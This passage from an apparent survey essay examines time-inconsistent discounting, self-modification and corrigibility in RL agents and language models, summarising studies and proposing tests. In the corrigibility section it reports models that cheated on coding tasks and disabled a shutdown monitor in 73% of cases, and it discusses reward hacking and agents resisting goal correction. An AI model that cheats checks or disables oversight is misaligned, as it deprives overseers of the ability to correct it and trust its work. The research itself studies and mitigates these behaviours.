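Everitt and colleagues take these results to suggest that some versions of Sarsa are naturally inconsistency-considering and that Q-learning is naturally inconsistency-ignoring. The evidence is indirect, because the supervisors in both studies changed the agents' actions, not their reward functions.

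### Recent attempts to get both

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests a practical way for an agent to judge changes by its present values. Whenever a reward differs markedly from what the agent expected, the agent trains one copy of itself with the new experience and one without it. It scores both copies using its present estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

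In one test, a version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raised the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary learner exploited the switch, while the screened agent kept gathering diamonds. Across seven tasks, the screened agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In five of them, freezing the learned reward model after early training was enough, so the screening mattered mainly where that model contained errors.

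The screened agent resembles the inconsistency-considering design because it predicts how learning will change its later behaviour and judges the result by its present values. It also shares that design's weakness. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences, and they had to train the agent first on data with no exploitable rewards. If the agent had started with a preference for rocks, as in the original grid, the same check could have led it to reject the user's correction.

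In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) objects that Orseau and Armstrong's approach works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and any shutdown signals. Hudson's method lets the agent understand that people can change its goal. It first lets the agent refuse, without penalty, updates sent through an approved channel, so the agent has no reason to put effort into blocking them. It then replaces the agent's goal with one that rewards each action immediately. The reward is the long-run value the action would have under the old goal if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them.

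In the three-route example, going past the user would be worth 7 if the agent refused the correction, and going around would be worth 5. Under the new goal, going past and accepting the correction is worth 7 plus the bonus, so the agent does that.

Hudson's new goal gives no weight to future rewards, so no self would give up anything to control another. This removes the motive for goal preservation. The agent still behaves far-sightedly because the old goal's long-run values are built into each immediate reward.

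The method also distinguishes approved corrections from other interference. In one grid, an agent could receive shutdown signals from an approved source and an unapproved one, and had a button to disable each. Agents with the transformed goal usually disabled only the unapproved source, while agents trained in other ways almost never did this.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected the intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1%. The models still cheated about 90% of the time. This fits the theory, because the transformation removes resistance to correction without changing the original goal.

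Under the guarantee, the agent is still indifferent between an action that happens to block updates and one that doesn't if both earn the same reward, so Hudson advises ensuring that disrupting the channel loses the agent at least a little reward. The guarantee also requires that the original goal not depend on which goal the agent has later, a condition much like the state-based assumption.

### The same design applied to a hyperbolic discounter

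If a designer makes a hyperbolic discounter ignore its inconsistency in the same way, so that on Monday it plans as if Monday's self will make every later choice, the result is the naive discounter. This design removes the motive for self-modification but not the preference reversal. In the choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, the agent sees no reason on Monday to rewrite its weights, because it expects to wait for the 30. On Tuesday it takes the 16.

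Ignoring the inconsistency is useful in the rocks-and-diamonds grid because the later self has the better goal, which reflects the user's knowledge of an error in the first reward function. Tuesday's self has no such advantage over Monday's, since it prefers the 16 only because Tuesday has arrived. A designer can therefore want people to be able to overrule the agent's first self without wanting its preferences to change merely because time has passed.

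Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can account for one kind of change while ignoring another. A hyperbolic discounter could therefore foresee changes in its discount weights but plan as if its reward function will stay the same. On Monday it would gain 2 by fixing its weights to dates, and on Tuesday it would still accept a correction to its reward function.

However, how the agent binds itself would matter. Instead of fixing its weights, it could install a rule to wait for the 30 whatever happens. The agent would rate both options equally, because it plans as if nobody will correct it. But if the user discovered on Tuesday that the 30 was a mistake and changed the reward function, an agent with this rule would still wait for the 30.

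## Built agents that discount inconsistently

Researchers have built several agents that discount inconsistently. Some broke their own plans, and in other cases the designers changed the discounting to prevent that. Almost none of these agents could bind or edit their later selves, so neither result shows that an agent would rewrite itself if it could.

### A simulated agent that procrastinates

Lamont and colleagues tested an approximation of AIμ, an agent like AIXI except that it already knows its environment, so learning can't change its plans. The approximation plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of evaluating them all. The agent faced the power discounter's choice between a reward of 4 at any step and a six-step path to a reward of 1,000. Taking the 4 sent it back to the start of the path.

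Each run lasted 200 steps. At every step, Lamont and colleagues read the agent's plan from its search tree and checked whether the agent's action matched its plan from the previous step.

| Discounting | Setting | Actions that broke the previous plan | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Factor of 0.4 or less | 0 | 792 |
| Geometric | Factor of 0.6 or more | 0 | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + κ × delay) | κ below 1.8 | 0 | 33,000 |
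| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | 200 | 792 |
| Hyperbolic | κ above 1.8 | 0 | 792 |
| Power, t^−1.01 | One setting only | 0 | 15,412 |

With κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the reward of 4 once more and then follow the path to the reward of 1,000. It never started down the path and earned 2.4% of what the far-sighted agents earned.

Agents with a higher κ took the same actions and earned the same 792, but they had planned those actions from the start. Someone who saw only the actions could not tell the procrastinator from an agent that was merely impatient. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that when an agent doesn't discount exponentially, its behaviour alone does not reveal enough about its rewards to identify the best policy for it.

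The discount formula does not fully explain the procrastination at κ = 1.8. Over the agent's ten-step planning horizon, the formula values setting out immediately at about 101 and taking the 4 first at about 90. An exact planner would set out immediately, so the approximate planner probably contributed to the delay. With a steeper discount curve, even an exact planner would procrastinate. At κ = 10, setting out immediately is worth about 19.8 and taking the 4 first is worth about 20.5, and the agent would face the same comparison again at the next step.

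### Hyperbolic discounting in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions that earn reward. Most of its algorithms use a constant discount factor, which lets them calculate the value of a situation from the value of the next one. Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, used the same kind of calculation to approximate hyperbolic discounting. A constant factor γ multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by γᵗ, and the average of γᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1 is exactly the hyperbola 1/(1 + t). Their network therefore learns values for several constant factors at once and combines them.

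The combination uses the same weights at every step, so the agent restarts its hyperbolic discounting from the present each time it acts. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) keep the same constant discount factors but let their weights change during a game. At step t, they multiply each factor's original weight by γᵗ, where γ is that factor, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

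Suppose an agent starts with equal weights on the discount factors 0.5 and 0.9. After five steps, the weights are about 5% and 95%, because under the factor 0.5, rewards five steps away count for almost nothing in a plan made at the start. Miller and Yampolskiy expected an AGI to rewrite itself in essentially this way, but here the designers make the change before training begins.

Moghimi and colleagues trained the agents on 50 Atari video games, with three random seeds per game. The table compares the time-consistent agent with each alternative. Only the first two rows include a mean, because some geometric agents scored so close to zero that percentage gains became arbitrarily large.

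| Compared with | Could the other agent see the time step? | Games in which the time-consistent agent did better | Mean gain | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic agent of Fedus and colleagues | No | 39 | 39.89% | 18.14% |
| The same agent with a clock | Yes | 33 | 15.73% | 8.02% |
| Geometric agent with a factor of 0.99 | No | 40 | Not reported | 51.3% |
| Agent that learns ten factors but acts on the largest | No | 36 | Not reported | 17.0% |

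The second row is the fairest test of consistency because both agents could see the time step and differed only in whether their weights changed with it. The gain is less than half as large as in the first row, which suggests that much of the first row's improvement came from letting the agent see the time step.

The remaining gain doesn't measure how much the agent's first self loses when its plans are broken. Moghimi and colleagues compared average game scores, with each reward capped in size, whereas the first self gives later rewards less weight. The time-consistent agent also has an advantage in long games because it becomes more patient. With their hyperbolic discount function, 1/(1 + 0.05t), the inconsistent agent always gives a reward 20 steps away half the weight of an immediate one, while the time-consistent agent gives it about 98% of that weight by step 1,000.

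The agent that acts on its largest factor is a partial check on this explanation, because it is patient throughout. It scored lower than the time-consistent agent in most games, but it had no clock. A patient geometric agent with a clock would be a better comparison, but the experiment did not include one. The result therefore shows only that restarting the hyperbolic discount curve at every step was a poor way to score points in most of these games. Consistency does not always raise total reward, and the agent that scrapped its reward machine at step 10 is a counterexample.

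### Two meanings of preference reversal

Moghimi and colleagues say their time-consistent agent captures preference reversals. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) object that Fedus and colleagues' agent cannot model reversals because its policy does not change with time. Both claims seem backwards if a reversal means abandoning a plan.

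A hyperbolic discounter may, at a single moment, prefer $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow but prefer $1.10 in 366 days to $1 in 365 days. An agent whose discount weights are fixed to calendar dates acts on both preferences, taking the $1 today and waiting for the $1.10 a year later. An agent that restarts its discount curve at each choice takes the $1 both times.

A stronger preference for early rewards can look like a preference reversal. In an investment simulation by Moghimi and colleagues, an agent could spend its money on a goal at period 15 or wait for one worth twice as much at period 30. It chose the earlier goal in about 44% of runs with hyperbolic discounting and 28% with a geometric factor of 0.99. But the hyperbolic agent gave the later date 70% of the earlier date's weight, compared with 86% for the geometric agent. A geometric factor of about 0.976 would also have given 70%, so steeper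 discounting could explain the difference without a change of plan.

Schultheis and colleagues also explain why a consistent agent might have a hyperbolic discount curve. Suppose a promised reward could disappear at a constant rate that the agent doesn't know. When the agent averages over the possible rates, the probability that the reward survives t days can be 1/(1 + t). If the reward is still available after m days, the agent infers that the rate is probably low, and the probability that it lasts another t days rises to (1 + m)/(1 + m + t). A hyperbolic agent that had fixed its curve to calendar dates would have the same relative weights. An agent can therefore make the same choices today as a hyperbolic discounter and still keep its plans.

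Designers can also leave the disagreement in place and train the agent to plan around it. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) takes this approach, which corresponds to Strotz's consistent planning.

### Language models that give up waiting

Other researchers have tested language models whose discounting nobody designed. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat immediately or get two by waiting. At each of 20 steps, a model could claim a reward of 1 and stop, or keep waiting for a reward of 2 at the end.

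The test consisted of 84,540 runs with eight models, all well behind the best models of late 2026. On average across conditions, the models gave up in 17.6% of runs, including 6.2% at the first step.

Discounting could explain some of the claims at the first step, but not the later ones. With n steps left, claiming is worth 1 and waiting is worth 2 · d(n), where d(n) is the weight of a reward n steps away. As n falls, d(n) rises, so waiting becomes more attractive at every step. An agent with the weights 1/(1 + kn) and 20 steps to go would wait if k were below 0.05, and would then keep waiting. An agent with any other fixed discount curve that falls with delay would also claim either immediately or never.

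About two thirds of the claims came after the first step, so they need another explanation. Occasional lapses would be enough to produce the total. If a model that was still waiting had a 0.7% chance of claiming at each later step, the total would rise from 6.2% to about 17.6%. However, the pattern varied between models, and two became more likely to claim near the end.

The prompts had a much larger effect. Telling a model to act as a child multiplied its odds of giving up at a given step by 8.65 compared with an adult persona, and a senior persona multiplied them by 5.60. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas, nearly every run reached the end. This suggests that many of the models were acting out their assigned personas, which makes even the claims at the first step weak evidence of discounting.

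The models' explanations also resembled human accounts of self-control. Models that gave up early mostly cited desire, while those that gave up later more often cited costs and benefits or fatigue. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were probably reproducing how people describe such situations, not running out of willpower. Requiring the models to question themselves before acting slightly increased the odds of giving up.

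The test could not have detected the reversal that hyperbolic discounting predicts, because the smaller reward was always available immediately. To detect it, the test would need to offer the choice while both rewards are still some way off, and again when the smaller one is due.

### Other measurements of time preference

When asked directly about money, language models seem more patient than people, though not reliably so. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire to estimate k in the weight 1/(1 + k × delay). Their estimates were below 0.005 for language models and about 0.013 for people. With delay measured in days, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days at the human rate and after more than 200 days at the models' rates.

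These estimates leave open whether the models discount hyperbolically, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge. The models' preferences also varied with context. Reasoning step by step made a small model more biased towards the present but a larger one unusually patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models it tested did not respond to delays and rewards in the regular way that ordinary discounting predicts.

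A model may also give hyperbolic answers because it is imitating people. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), one model explained that it had no use for money and had estimated how a typical person would answer, citing David Laibson's research on hyperbolic discounting. This explanation may not describe how the model really chose, but it shows that knowledge of the theory can bias the measurement.

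*EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose for a user between $100 immediately and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. It estimates the annual interest rate that best fits each model's choices and scores how reliably the model follows it. If the implied rate fell as the delay grew, the model would be discounting more steeply over short delays, as in hyperbolic discounting. But this would describe its preferences at only one time, and a model that discounts by calendar date, which is time-consistent, could give the same answers.

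Discounting is also hard to separate from poor planning. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates separate parameters for discounting, looking only one step ahead, choosing randomly and repeating earlier actions. In its experiments, models' answers to standard questions about matters such as fairness did not consistently predict how those models acted in games. Their answers about delayed money may not consistently predict their actions either. The method uses a constant discount factor, so it also can't identify time-inconsistent discounting.

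Designers can change some of these preferences directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a chosen pattern to the internal activity of a small language model. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of the model favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger changes damaged its writing. The model had no part in choosing the edit, so the experiment does not show whether it would have chosen such a change itself.

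### An agent that removes its own temptation

The closest known case of an artificial agent binding itself comes from computational neuroscience. *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) describes simulated agents that first choose between two situations. One offers a small immediate reward or a larger delayed reward, and the other offers only the larger one. An agent that picks the second situation prevents itself from later choosing the small reward.

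A hyperbolic discounter facing a choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday could act on Monday to enter a situation that offers only the 30.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish compared four learning models, and only one bound itself in this way. That model combines many geometric learners with different discount rates, as Fedus and colleagues later did. The other three produced hyperbolic discounting only in special cases. *Discounting of reward sequences* reports that one of these three also bound itself after a small change, but the simulations showing this are unpublished.

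The successful agent could learn from experience that one situation led to the smaller reward and the other to the larger, so it did not need an explicit forecast of its own weakness. The values an agent learns can therefore give it foresight without separate reasoning about its later self.

The model was also very sensitive to the exact shape of the discount curve. Kurth-Nelson and Redish applied it to two people whose answers both fitted a hyperbola with k of about 1. The model predicted that only one of them would choose to remove the temptation. An estimate of k alone may therefore be too crude to predict whether an agent will bind itself.

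The simulated agent gave up no reward for the restriction and could not change its discount weights. There appears to be no published experiment in which an artificial agent gives up reward to restrict its later choices or edits its own discounting, although people have accepted costly restrictions in field experiments.

### What a direct test would need

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) is a theoretical paper that models a task as a network of choices. The agent can delete later options, as a deadline does, or give something up in advance to place extra rewards along its route. An experimenter could build such a task for a learning agent and measure how much it would give up to make these changes.

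The experimenter should set the agent's discount weights, since a language model might buy a commitment only because it has read about people doing so. The experimenter would first check that an agent choosing between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday plans on Monday to wait, but takes the 16 on Tuesday. In the test itself, the experimenter would offer on Monday to fix the agent's weights for a fee. A sophisticated hyperbolic agent should pay up to 2, and a geometric agent should pay nothing. As a control, the experimenter could also offer an edit that does nothing, because an agent that paid for both would not be responding to the effect of the real one.

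The agent must also be able to predict what the edit will do. An ordinary Q-learning agent might ignore the offer because its algorithm doesn't account for later changes to its policy, so this result would not be evidence against the theory.

A stronger test would let the agent choose among several edits. Suppose it will have to choose between 16 tomorrow and 20 the day after, and later between 16 nine days from now and 20 ten days from now. Its present hyperbolic weights favour the 16 in the first choice and the 20 in the second. Switching to geometric discounting could not secure both, because the first requires a daily discount factor below 0.8 and the second a factor above 0.8. If the agent is protecting its present preferences, it should instead keep its present hyperbolic weights and attach them to fixed calendar dates.

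Moghimi and colleagues have already built most of what such a test requires. Their two hyperbolic agents with clocks differ only in whether their weights change with the time step, so an experimenter could let an agent give up points at the start of a game to edit itself from one kind into the other. The agent should be free to reverse the edit later. If the edit has changed its weights, the later self should leave it in place even when reversing it would lose it no points.
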